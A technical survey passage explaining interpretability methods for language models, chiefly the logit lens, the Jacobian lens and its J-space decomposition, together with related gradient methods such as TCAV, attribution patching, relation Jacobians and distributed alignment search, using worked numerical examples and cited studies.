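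"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tested whether the lens depends on the same directions as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, it identified the directions with the most influence on the lens, replaced each with its average value, and measured the change in the model's output. The directions' effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens draws on information the model uses, but it leaves open whether the lens's top-ranked words describe the current step or the coming answer.

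### Words in place of labels

Unlike a probe, either lens can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, because the vocabulary supplies the labels. However, a concept can appear under its own name only if it has a token. *Reading Between the Dots* gives an intent to deceive as an example of something harder to read, although someone might infer it from related words in the list. Single tokens can also be ambiguous. On the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scores "bug" far above "insect" in the open model Qwen3.5-2B. But "bug" has the same unembedding row whether it means a software fault or an insect, so its score does not show which meaning the model is representing. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divided the rows into features shared between tokens and found that features for software defects contributed most to the difference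 between the two scores.

He and colleagues also found that the text used to fit a lens affects which words it produces. They used ridge regression to fit two linear lenses for Qwen3.5-9B, one on English text and one on Chinese text. When applied to the same activations, the two lenses gave different top tokens for up to 94% of prompts. An English top token is therefore weak evidence that the model was working in English. Jacobian lenses depend on the fitting text in the same way.

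A probe can succeed where the logit lens fails. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026), a study of how video models represent motion, interprets such a gap as information that is present but not yet aligned with the output. The gap can persist to the last layer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines models trained to describe another model's activations. After further training, some of them stopped reporting a concept that probes could still find in their own activations.

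A word's rank in the lens does not show whether the model uses it. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks high at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that mentions "plasma" and then repeats the phrase leading up to it. The model correctly predicted that "plasma" would come next, but the lens ranked the word low at the last position until the final layers. The lens ranked it unusually high at the earlier position, so the information may have stayed there until attention retrieved it.

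### Subtracting one reading from another

At intermediate layers, common words often crowd out more informative ones. In Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the logit lens gives words such as "not" and "more" for both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, removes what two such prompts share:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations $h_c$ and $h_k$ at the same layer and position.
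2. Subtract one from the other.
3. Multiply the difference by the unembedding, which gives $W_U(h_c - h_k)$.
4. Read the tokens with the highest scores, which belong to the first prompt, and those with the lowest, which belong to the second.

Without the rescaling step, this is the same as subtracting one prompt's logit-lens scores from the other's. Tuomi omits this step and reports that including it does not change the top five tokens. From layer 8 on, the hot-dog side gave words such as "fried", "crispy" and "delicious". The cold-dog side gave words about pets, such as "grooming", and these became clearer by layer 20.

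The two prompts have to match closely. Tuomi compared reading a novel with watching a lecture, using sentences that ended in "boring" or "dull". When the final words differed, the difference between the activations at layer 1 was about ten times longer than when they matched, and word endings such as "ly" and "ers" obscured the topic. It also helps if the model predicts the same next token for both prompts. At the word "Japan" in "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", the model predicts "is" both times. Subtraction cancels that prediction and leaves "city" and "capitals" for the first prompt and "currencies" and "denomination" for the second. The method can therefore reveal information that the model is holding for later use. But the researcher has to choose the contrast, which gives up part of the logit lens's advantage over a probe.

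The difference can also include things that do not affect the prediction. Tuomi split the hot-dog contrast into how edible, how pet-like and how hot the subject was. At layer 20, they moved the cold-dog activation towards the hot-dog one along each direction and measured how much of the probability given to food and animal words went to food words. This share rose from 0 to 0.03 when they changed edibility alone, to 0.01 when they changed pet-likeness alone, and to 0.98 when they changed both. Changing temperature had almost no effect, although it accounted for a large part of the difference.

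The particular words in a reading deserve little weight. Tuomi tried four contrasts on five copies of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random initialisation. The top ten tokens had an average overlap of 0.08 between copies, where 1 would mean identical lists, yet all 20 readings favoured the right side of the contrast. Tuomi also selected the published examples from several hundred readings, so they do not show how often the method produces a legible result.

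### How strong a concept must be to appear

A concept can also be missing from the list because it is too weak to stand out from chance. For this case Tuomi uses a *visibility threshold*. Let $f$ be the squared cosine between the vector being read and a token's unembedding row, which is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along that row. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given row varies around zero with a variance of about $1/d$. Among $V$ tokens, counting both positive and negative alignments, the largest squared cosine that chance produces is about $2\ln(2V)/d$. If the rest of the vector, a share of $1-f$, points in a random direction, the token stands out only when $f$ is greater than $(1-f)\,2\ln(2V)/d$. Setting the two equal gives

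$$f^* = \frac{2\ln(2V)}{d + 2\ln(2V)}.$$

For Phi-2, which has activations of 2,560 entries and a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, the threshold is 0.89%. For a model with 8,192 entries and 128,000 tokens, it would be 0.30%, so weaker concepts can exceed it in a wider model. In the hot-dog contrast, "delicious" reached 1.9% by layer 24, at the position where the model predicts the next word.

Averaging several contrasts can bring a weak concept above the threshold. At the word "dog" in "hot dog", the best food word ranked 18th in Pythia-1.4B and 61st in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But a probe trained on other food and animal nouns classified the hot dog as food with a probability of at least 0.99 in both models. Tuomi then averaged the differences between "hot dog" and five other phrases, such as "angry dog" and "stray dog". Averaging partly cancels what is particular to each comparison and keeps the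 food content. The best food word rose to fourth place in Pythia, at about 1.3 times the threshold, and to 21st in Qwen, where it was still below the threshold.

The threshold is only a rough guide, because real activations are not random apart from one concept. The logit lens also gives higher scores to tokens with longer unembedding rows, which the threshold doesn't account for. In layer 5 of Phi-2, "Fried" was the top-scoring token at "dog" with an alignment of only 0.6%. And if a layer uses different coordinates from the output, the threshold can't be used to judge how strongly the model represents a concept. In the earlier example, the activation (0, 1) represents only a spider, yet its alignment with the row for "spider" is zero. The Jacobian lens is meant to correct for such changes of coordinates by averaging the model's gradients.

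## The Jacobian lens: directions from averaged gradients

The logit lens decodes an activation as though the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first multiplies the activation by a matrix that estimates how the remaining layers would transform it, on average over many texts. Other researchers had already used Jacobians for single relations, such as the relation between a musician and their instrument. Gurnee and colleagues use one matrix per layer for everything the model might say.

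### The matrix and the reading

A small change to an activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, alters the final residual stream at the same position and, through attention, at later positions. Each affected position $t'$ has its own Jacobian, and the lens uses their average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

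The average runs over source positions $t$, target positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and the texts of a general corpus, which the formula calls prompts. If the residual stream has $d$ entries, $J_\ell$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Researchers compute it once for each layer and then use it to read any activation from that layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

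Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, giving a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The top-ranked words are the ones the activation most inclines the model to say, now or later.

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. The two lenses also give similar readings in the last few layers. Layers add to the residual stream, so the Jacobian at the same position is the identity plus the Jacobian of what the later layers add. The identity dominates near the output. In earlier layers the second term is larger, and it includes the changes of coordinates that the logit lens ignores.

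Multiplying the two matrices gives $W_U J_\ell$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's *J-lens vector* $v$. Apart from the rescaling step, the token's score is $v \cdot h_\ell$, the same calculation as for a linear probe. The lens therefore acts as a set of probes, one per token, with directions that come from gradients instead of labelled examples.

A J-lens vector is also a steering direction. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a small step along it raises the token's score more, on average over contexts, than a step of the same length in any other direction. In any one context, the effect of a small step $\delta$ on the score is the dot product of $\delta$ with that context's gradient. Averaging these products gives the dot product of $\delta$ with the average gradient, which is largest when $\delta$ points in the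 direction of the average gradient. The result includes the fixed weights in the final rescaling but not the division by the vector's length, which varies between contexts.

A small example shows the calculation. Let the unembedding rows be (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "ant", and let a middle-layer activation be $h = (0.2, 1)$. The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0.2 and "ant" a score of 1, so it ranks "ant" first. Now suppose the corpus consists of two prompts with these Jacobians:

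$$J^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the average by $h$ gives (1, 0.2), so "spider" ranks first. The J-lens vectors are (0, 1) for "spider" and (1, 0) for "ant", the reverse of the unembedding rows.

The correction comes from the entries that equal 1 in both prompts, which swap the two coordinates. A lens made from either prompt alone would also have ranked "spider" first, with a score of 1.1 or 0.9, but it would have assigned "spider" the vector (0.5, 1) or (−0.5, 1). These vectors differ because the first coordinate raises the score of "spider" in one prompt and lowers it in the other. Averaging changes the direction by canceling these context-specific effects.

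### Computing the matrix

Each row of a Jacobian is the gradient of one entry of the final vector. *Backpropagation*, the procedure that also trains neural networks, starts from one number and works backwards through the layers to find its gradient with respect to every activation. A full Jacobian therefore takes one backward pass for each of the $d$ entries. The pseudocode that Gurnee and colleagues published works as follows:

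1. Run the model on a text and save the activations at every layer.
2. Choose one entry of the final residual stream, add up its values at all positions, and backpropagate from the total.
3. At each layer, average the gradients over positions. This gives one row of that layer's matrix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every entry.
5. Average the matrices over all the texts.

Each backward pass goes through every layer, so the matrices for all layers can be computed together. Step 2 can include every position because an activation has no effect on earlier positions, so the gradients for those positions are zero.

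The formula averages over target positions, but the pseudocode and *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's reference code, sum over them. If the formula gives every pair of positions equal weight, the two versions differ only in scale. A text of $T$ tokens has $T(T+1)/2$ pairs, so the pseudocode's result is $(T+1)/2$ times the average, or 64.5 times for a text of 128 tokens. The final rescaling removes this factor, so the ranking stays the same. But the formula could also mean an average over targets for each source position, followed by an average over sources. The matrices would then differ by more than scale. In the 128-token text, the first token has 128 targets and the last has one, so early tokens would count for more in the sum than in the average.

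Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles the models' training data. For a residual stream with 4,096 entries, this takes about 4.1 million backward passes, many of which can run in parallel. Ordinary hardware is enough for small models. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports that fitting the lens for 23 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B on 100 texts took about 11 hours on a laptop.

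Fewer texts may be enough. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as 10 sequences, and more data improved it modestly. The notes to the reference code describe about 100 sequences as usable. Each sequence contains 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, so even ten provide many samples, though pairs from the same text share a context.

Using fewer backward passes per text also saves computation. A pass can start from any weighted sum of the final vector's entries. If the weights $r$ are random, for example each +1 or −1, the pass returns the row $r^{\top}J$. Multiplying the column $r$ by this row gives $rr^{\top}J$, which equals $J$ on average, because $rr^{\top}$ averages to the identity matrix. *jspace-lenses*, a collection of fitted lenses, uses this method with 32 random projections for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model's residual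 stream has 3,584 entries, so the method needs 112 times fewer passes. The estimate from each text is noisier, but much of the noise averages out over 1,000 texts.

Once the matrix has been computed, reading an activation takes one more matrix multiplication than it does with the logit lens. To monitor a single word, a researcher needs only the dot product of the activation and that word's J-lens vector.

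Mistakes in the code are easy to miss. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four wrong attempts that all gave plausible results, with errors that were found only by comparison with a published lens. One error was to save the activation entering a layer instead of the one leaving it, and the resulting lens still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published one. The reference code also skips the first few source positions and the last one, which has no later targets and would add a matrix close to the identity.

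Sensible words in the output are therefore a poor test of an implementation. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* describes two better tests. Its code reproduced the logit lens exactly when $J_\ell$ was set to the identity. Its gradients also agreed, to within one part in a million, with the measured effects of small changes to the activations. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation that ran on a single Mac, made a similar comparison and found agreement to within 1–2%.

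### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the way the concept is used in that context. Suppose a direction represents spiders. In a text that asks for a number of legs, a small step along it might raise the score of "8". In a text about phobias it might raise "afraid", and in a text about animals that spin webs it might raise "spider". If the tendency to say "spider" recurs across prompts while the particular uses vary, it will stand out in the average of their Jacobians.

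This is exact as a claim about average effects, because averaging and matrix multiplication can happen in either order. It is less certain that averaging isolates a disposition to say the word. Averaging preserves any effect that recurs with the same sign, including common associations such as that between spiders and webs. It can also cancel an effect that matters in every context if the sign of that effect varies. In the two-prompt example, the first coordinate always influences the score of "spider", but the J-lens vector for "spider" is zero in that coordinate.

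In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied what the average selects. In each of four open models, they computed 768 Jacobians from a middle layer to the last and compared them with their mean. The mean's singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions, were unlike those of the individual Jacobians.

The average Jacobian can differ from the Jacobian in every context, even in two dimensions. If the Jacobian triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged in one context, and does the reverse in another, the average doubles both, which neither Jacobian does. The lens is meant to capture an average tendency, so this mismatch doesn't refute it, but $J_\ell h_\ell$ can be a poor estimate of what the model will do with an activation on a particular text.

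Ostrow and colleagues also worked out how strongly a direction affects the averaged output. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the response to a small step along $v$. The other two are fractions between 0 and 1. *Lag coherence*, $\rho_\tau$, is the fraction of that size that remains after averaging over target positions, and *context coherence*, $\rho_c$, is the fraction of the result that remains after also averaging over contexts. In the two-prompt example, a step of length 1 along the first coordinate produces the responses (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 1). Each has length 1.12, but their average has length 1, so the context coherence is 0.89. A step along the second coordinate produces (1, 0) in both prompts, so its context coherence is 1.

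The loss can be total. Ostrow and colleagues construct a model with the Jacobian

$$K = s\left(e_1e_1^{\top} \pm e_2e_2^{\top}\right),$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are two directions at right angles and $s$ is the strength of the effect. The sign varies at random between contexts and alternates from one target position to the next. Both directions have equally strong effects every time, but the average contains only $e_1$. Nearly all the variation in the model's activations could lie along $e_2$, and no J-lens vector would have any component in that direction.

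Ostrow and colleagues tested how much of this happens in trained networks, using two-layer transformers trained on sequences generated from three hidden states. In one experiment, an extra symbol marked when to read a state as its opposite. The first state was never reversed, the second was reversed one time in eight, and the third was reversed half the time. The lens ranked the states in that order, as the theory predicts. For an ideal predictor, the third state's context coherence would be zero, but in the transformers it was much higher. The networks may have converted the state into a form that no longer depended on the extra symbol. If larger models do the same, fewer effects would cancel than the theory suggests, but these were tiny networks on an easy task.

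Averaging over target positions favours slowly changing information. In another experiment, the hidden states moved around a ring at different speeds, and the lens ranked the stationary state highest in almost every run. Ostrow and colleagues compare a stationary state to the topic of a document, and a fast-moving state to word type, which can change with every word. They propose variants called *ω-J-lenses*, which weight the target positions by a wave of a chosen frequency instead of weighting them equally. In the toy models, each frequency emphasised the states that moved at a matching speed.

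Squaring opposite effects before averaging stops them from cancelling. *JLD* (2026) does this with image encoders, using the lens to estimate how different two images look to people. It averages the squared responses of the encoder's output and keeps the 64 directions with the largest totals. In the two-prompt example, squaring turns both 0.5 and −0.5 into 0.25, so the average shows that the first coordinate matters. But it no longer shows whether a step along that coordinate makes "spider" more or less likely, which is essential for reading words, though not needed for comparing images.

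### Variants of the recipe

For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues used the penultimate layer as the formula's "final" residual stream, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings. They suggest that the last layer specialises in making small adjustments to the next-token probabilities and carries less meaning.

An activation can change both what information attention carries to later positions and which positions it draws on. A standard gradient includes both effects, while a gradient computed with the attention patterns frozen includes only the first. Removing a J-lens direction from the activations sometimes affected the output more when the direction was computed with frozen patterns.

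The Jacobians can be combined by taking their mean or their median. Some Jacobians are far larger than others, and the median is less sensitive to these extreme values. But it also discards real effects that occur in a minority of contexts. If a direction raises a word's score by 10 in a tenth of contexts and has no effect in the rest, the mean effect is 1 and the median is 0. In practice the differences were small, though the mean, combined with the penultimate layer, was slightly better at finding intermediate concepts. Excluding the first few tokens, or positions followed by punctuation, made no meaningful difference.

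Restricting the targets to the present position makes the method more like the logit lens, while restricting them to later positions isolates the activation's effect on later text. Gurnee and colleagues found their results fairly stable across these choices. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences on the open model Qwen3-8B.

They first measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total, and this concentration increased in later layers. In some of these pairs, the target was at or near the source. Others included a position that affected many later positions or received information from many earlier ones. A few strong pairs therefore dominate the average, even though it gives each pair equal weight.

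Yan and colleagues then refitted the lens on 200 texts using only some of the pairs. They tested it on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The second column of the table gives the average number of combinations of layer and position at which the concept was among the lens's top ten words. The third gives the average number of consecutive layers, counting back from the output, in which the top word was the actual next token.

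| Pairs included | Places where the concept appears | Layers that show the next token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 | 0.63 |

Keeping the strongest fifth of the pairs helped on average, but not on the multi-step reasoning prompts, where the count fell from 16.6 to 16.4. A higher count is also ambiguous, because the measure doesn't penalise a lens for showing a concept where the model isn't using it. The last two rows suggest that both present and later targets help reveal intermediate concepts. Yan and colleagues expected removing the same-position pairs to separate these concepts from next-token predictions, but it weakened both.

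### The J-space

The J-lens vectors at a layer are *overcomplete*: there are more of them than the residual stream has dimensions. A model with 128,000 tokens and 4,096 residual stream dimensions has about 31 vectors per dimension. Combinations of these vectors can usually reproduce any activation in many different ways. If the earlier example included a third word, "insect", with the J-lens vector (1, 1), the activation (1, 1) could represent either an insect or a spider and an ant together.

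Gurnee and colleagues observed that only a few J-lens vectors are strongly active at a time. They therefore defined the *J-space* as the activations that a small number of J-lens vectors can reproduce with coefficients that are never negative. For a limit of $k$ vectors, this is the set

$$\mathcal{F}_k = \bigcup_{|S|=k}\Big\{\sum_{i\in S} a_i v_i \;:\; a_i \ge 0\Big\}.$$

The J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice $S$ of $k$ vectors. Each cone contains every nonnegative combination of the vectors in $S$. The formula in the paper's appendix uses the full span of $S$, which would allow negative coefficients, but the paper's text rules these out.

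In the three-word example with $k = 1$, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin, one for each word. It isn't a vector space, because adding two of its members can give a vector outside it. For example, "spider" plus "insect" is (1, 2), which lies on none of the rays. The nearest point in the J-space to the activation (0.2, 1) is (0, 1), on the ray for "spider". This is the activation's *J-space component*. The remainder, (0.2, 0), lies on the ray for "ant", but it counts as the non-J-space component because $k = 1$ allows only one word. Raising $k$ to 2 would expand the J-space to all activations with no negative entries.

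Trying every combination of 25 vectors out of 100,000 is impossible, so Gurnee and colleagues use an approximate method called *gradient pursuit* to look for the best one. It picks the J-lens vector that best matches the activation, then the one that best matches what remains, and so on, adjusting the coefficients of all the chosen vectors after each step. The resulting list is usually less repetitive than the lens's ordinary ranking. If "spider" and "spiders" have similar vectors, both can rank near the top, but once the decomposition includes one of them, adding the other explains little more of the activation.

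The usual limit of 25 comes from a comparison with random directions. Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction by less than a random direction would. They added a median of about 25 vectors in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5 and close to zero in the first third of the model. The chosen vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* cautions that this doesn't mean the J-space occupies a tenth of the model's dimensions.

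Ostrow and colleagues also prove by construction that the directions an averaged Jacobian selects can explain almost none of the variance or almost all of it. The average depends on what happens when an activation changes, while variance measures how much activations differ across texts. The J-space's small share of variance therefore doesn't show that it is unimportant.

Because the J-space depends on $k$ and on the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues also propose a way to compare two versions of it, $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$. For each activation $x$, they measure the distance to the nearest point in each version, $d_{\mathcal{F}}(x)$ and $d_{\mathcal{G}}(x)$. The difference between the versions is

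$$\Delta(\mathcal{F},\mathcal{G}) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\big[(d_{\mathcal{F}}(x) - d_{\mathcal{G}}(x))^2\big]}.$$

Two versions count as close if they fit the model's activations about equally well, even if they have no vectors in common, so a small value doesn't guarantee that the two versions would give the same words.

### Limits built into the method

Like the logit lens, the J-lens can't name a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Prompt injection", for example, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. Gurnee and colleagues have developed extensions for longer phrases. Even with these, a concept with no settled name might appear only weakly across many words, or not at all.

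The output also has no grammar. A reading with "dog", "man" and "bite" would be the same whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. If the model keeps track of how its concepts relate to each other, the lens discards that information.

A less obvious limit comes from gradients. A Jacobian describes small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation. Let $f$ be the function that the remaining layers compute. The first-order prediction for an activation $h$, starting from a typical activation $h_0$, would be

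$$f(h) \approx f(h_0) + J(h - h_0).$$

The lens keeps only the term $Jh$. The rest doesn't depend on $h$, so it would add the same amount to the final vector for every activation. Leaving it out focuses the reading on the activation, but the lens then doesn't predict the final vector.

The approximation can also miss concepts that matter only when they are strong. Suppose a later layer outputs zero until a coordinate exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. If the coordinate stays near zero on almost all of the corpus, the average gradient is almost zero. On a text where the coordinate reaches 3, the layer outputs 2, but the lens shows almost no effect.

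Some readings make no sense even in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these reflect noise from the averaging, concepts without single-token names, or content they failed to recognise.

In roughly the first third of a model, most readings are noise. The J-lens vectors there lie in a small part of the residual stream, so the lens has few independent directions for telling words apart. These layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or the lens may be failing to read what is there. On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the error from replacing the remaining layers with the averaged Jacobian is largest in early layers and falls towards the output, which makes a failure of the lens plausible. But Gurnee and colleagues found, using a measurement that doesn't involve the lens, that Sonnet 4.5 begins to settle on one reading of an ambiguous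 word at about the depth where the lens starts to work. The two explanations could both be partly right, and neither result shows how much each contributes.

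## Other gradient-based methods: concept sensitivity, single-prompt Jacobians and fitted subspaces

The Jacobian lens differentiates a model's whole final vector and averages the result over a general corpus, so a researcher can use it without a particular concept in mind. Other gradient-based methods are narrower. Some differentiate a single score, some apply to only one prompt or one type of fact, and some use gradients only to train a direction.

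### Testing a probe's direction with a gradient

TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", starts with a linear probe and then uses a gradient to check whether the model's output responds to the probe's direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it for image classifiers. To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", a researcher fits a probe that separates striped pictures from random ones by their activations $h$ at one layer. The probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector $v$. She then differentiates the network's zebra score $s$ on each of many zebra pictures and calculates

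$$S(x) = \nabla_h s(x)\cdot v,$$

the rate at which the score rises as the activation moves towards "striped". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Suppose that $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and that the gradients on four zebra pictures are (1, 0.5), (2, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, −3). The sensitivities are 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and −1.8. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75, which suggests that stripes help. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that uses the average sensitivity instead, which is the dot product of $v$ and the average gradient. Here that average is −0.05, which suggests that stripes hurt.

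A meaningless direction can also get an extreme score. If the gradient is similar on every zebra picture, almost any direction will have a TCAV score near 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the concept vector, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The concepts they accepted in two widely used image classifiers included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

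TCAV would have shown that the probe in the earlier spider example, which read only the second of two identical coordinates, had found a direction the model doesn't use. The gradient there was (3, 0), so the sensitivity along the probe's direction, (0, 1), is zero. But a probe that weighted both coordinates equally would have a sensitivity of 2.1, even though the second coordinate has no effect on the output. A high TCAV score therefore shows that the output responds to at least part of the probe's direction, but not necessarily to all of it.

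### Estimating the effect of a swap

In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures how much some output score $M$ changes. A model with $N$ components needs $N$ such interventions for each pair of prompts. *Attribution patching*, which *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) credits to Neel Nanda, estimates all of them from one backward pass. If $a$ is the component's activation on the first prompt and $a'$ its activation on the second, the estimate is

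$$M(a') - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M\cdot(a'-a).$$

The gradient comes from the first prompt alone, and the result is one number per component.

The estimate can be far off because the swap is not a small change. If $M(a) = 4a - a^2$, with $a = 0$ and $a' = 3$, the gradient at $a$ is 4 and the predicted change is 12, but the true change is 3. The error comes entirely from the curvature of $M$. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that curvature also causes most of the error in practice, and corrects for it with one additional calculation of second derivatives. Another remedy is to average the gradient along the path from $a$ to $a'$. In this example, the gradient falls linearly from 4 to −2, so its average is 1 and the predicted change is 3, the correct value. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* uses integrated gradients, a method based on this idea.

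*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the simple estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects, as measured by exact patching, and were about twice as large on average. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of the error in GPT-2 to four components. In the robot-control model $\pi_{0.5}$, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and true effects (r = 0.09). The type of perturbation with the largest positive estimate had a negative true effect. Attribution patching is therefore a good way to choose which components to patch, but its estimates are a poor substitute for exact patching.

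### One matrix for one relation

A Jacobian can also describe how a model retrieves one type of fact. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied 47 relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. On "Miles Davis plays the", let $s$ be a middle-layer activation at the end of the musician's name, and let $o$ be the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". They differentiated $o$ with respect to $s$ and averaged over eight examples of the relation:

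$$W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial o}{\partial s}\right], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\left[o - \frac{\partial o}{\partial s}\,s\right], \qquad \hat{o} = \beta W s + b.$$

The Jacobian lens omits the constant $b$, but Hernandez and colleagues needed it to predict the output. They also needed the factor $\beta$, which was 2.25 for the open model GPT-J, because the Jacobian underestimated how far the output moves. For relations between forms of a word, however, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that the averaged Jacobian alone did nearly as well.

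For almost half of the relations, the formula gave the same first token as GPT-J for more than 60% of new subjects. It also beat a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples, which makes the comparison a fair test of what gradients add. The formula probably did better because each example gives the regression only one input and one output, while the Jacobian at that example also shows how every entry of the output would respond to a small change in any entry of the input.

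Other relations were not linear. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Failing to decode a fact linearly is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it.

Hernandez and colleagues also used the formula in reverse. From the difference between the outputs for "guitar" and "trumpet", they calculated a change to the activation for Miles Davis that should make the model say "guitar". Across relations, the success rate of such edits correlated strongly with the formula's accuracy (r = 0.84) when they chose the layers and other settings to make the edits work. The correlation was weaker when they chose the settings for accuracy.

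Applying the unembedding to the formula's output gives an *attribute lens*, which reads an activation for one chosen relation. Hernandez and colleagues tested it on 11,891 prompts designed to make GPT-J repeat a falsehood, such as two statements that the capital of England is Oslo followed by an incomplete third. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer on 2% of the prompts, while the attribute lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first on 54%. The subject's activation therefore often held the fact in a form the model could have converted into a word. But the lens does the conversion itself, using a matrix taken from prompts that ask for the fact, so the result does not show that the model was retrieving "London" while it wrote "Oslo".

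### Exact on one input

The methods so far use gradients as approximations. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) changes the gradient calculation so that a set of matrices reproduces the model's output almost exactly for a single prompt.

Many parts of a transformer multiply their input by a factor that depends on the input. For example, the activation function Swish is $x$ times a gate, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x = 2$ the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Golden treats the gate as a constant when differentiating. The slope is then 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives the output exactly. The ordinary derivative also includes the change in the gate, so it is 1.091, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.182 rather than 1.762.

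Golden does the same for the scale factor in each normalisation step and for the attention weights. The result is a *detached Jacobian*, with one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token's initial vector $x_i$, and the final vector is

$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}\,x_i.$$

The error was about a millionth of the output's variation in six families of open models run at full numerical precision. Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most" after the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", and the main output directions of its matrices decode to words such as "most" and "one".

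The detached Jacobian is exact only for the prompt it came from, and it doesn't predict the effect of changing that prompt. If $x$ rises from 2 to 2.1 in the Swish example, the output rises by 0.109, as the ordinary derivative predicts, but the detached one predicts 0.088. Reproducing the output exactly is also a weak test, because many matrices map any given input to its output. Golden's matrices are informative because they come from the model's weights.

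A matrix that changes with every prompt is also less useful for reading concepts, because it provides no fixed direction for "spider" that a researcher could look for in other prompts. The Jacobian lens provides a fixed direction, but its prediction for a particular prompt can be poor. Hernandez and colleagues take an intermediate approach, with one matrix for each relation.

### Learning which subspace to exchange

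*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses gradients to fit a subspace. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, designed it to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For the spider prompt, the algorithm might first identify the animal and then look up its number of legs. The search goes as follows:

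1. Choose a *base* prompt, about the animal that spins webs, and a *source* prompt that implies an ant.
2. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base prompt if its "animal" variable had the value from the source prompt. Here the answer is "6".
3. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at one layer.
4. Rotate both activations with a matrix $R$, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
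5. Compare the model's output with "6", and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to make that answer more likely.
6. Repeat with many pairs of prompts, without changing the model's weights.

If the columns of $P$ are the $k$ directions that the rotation selects, the edited activation is

$$h' = h_b + PP^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

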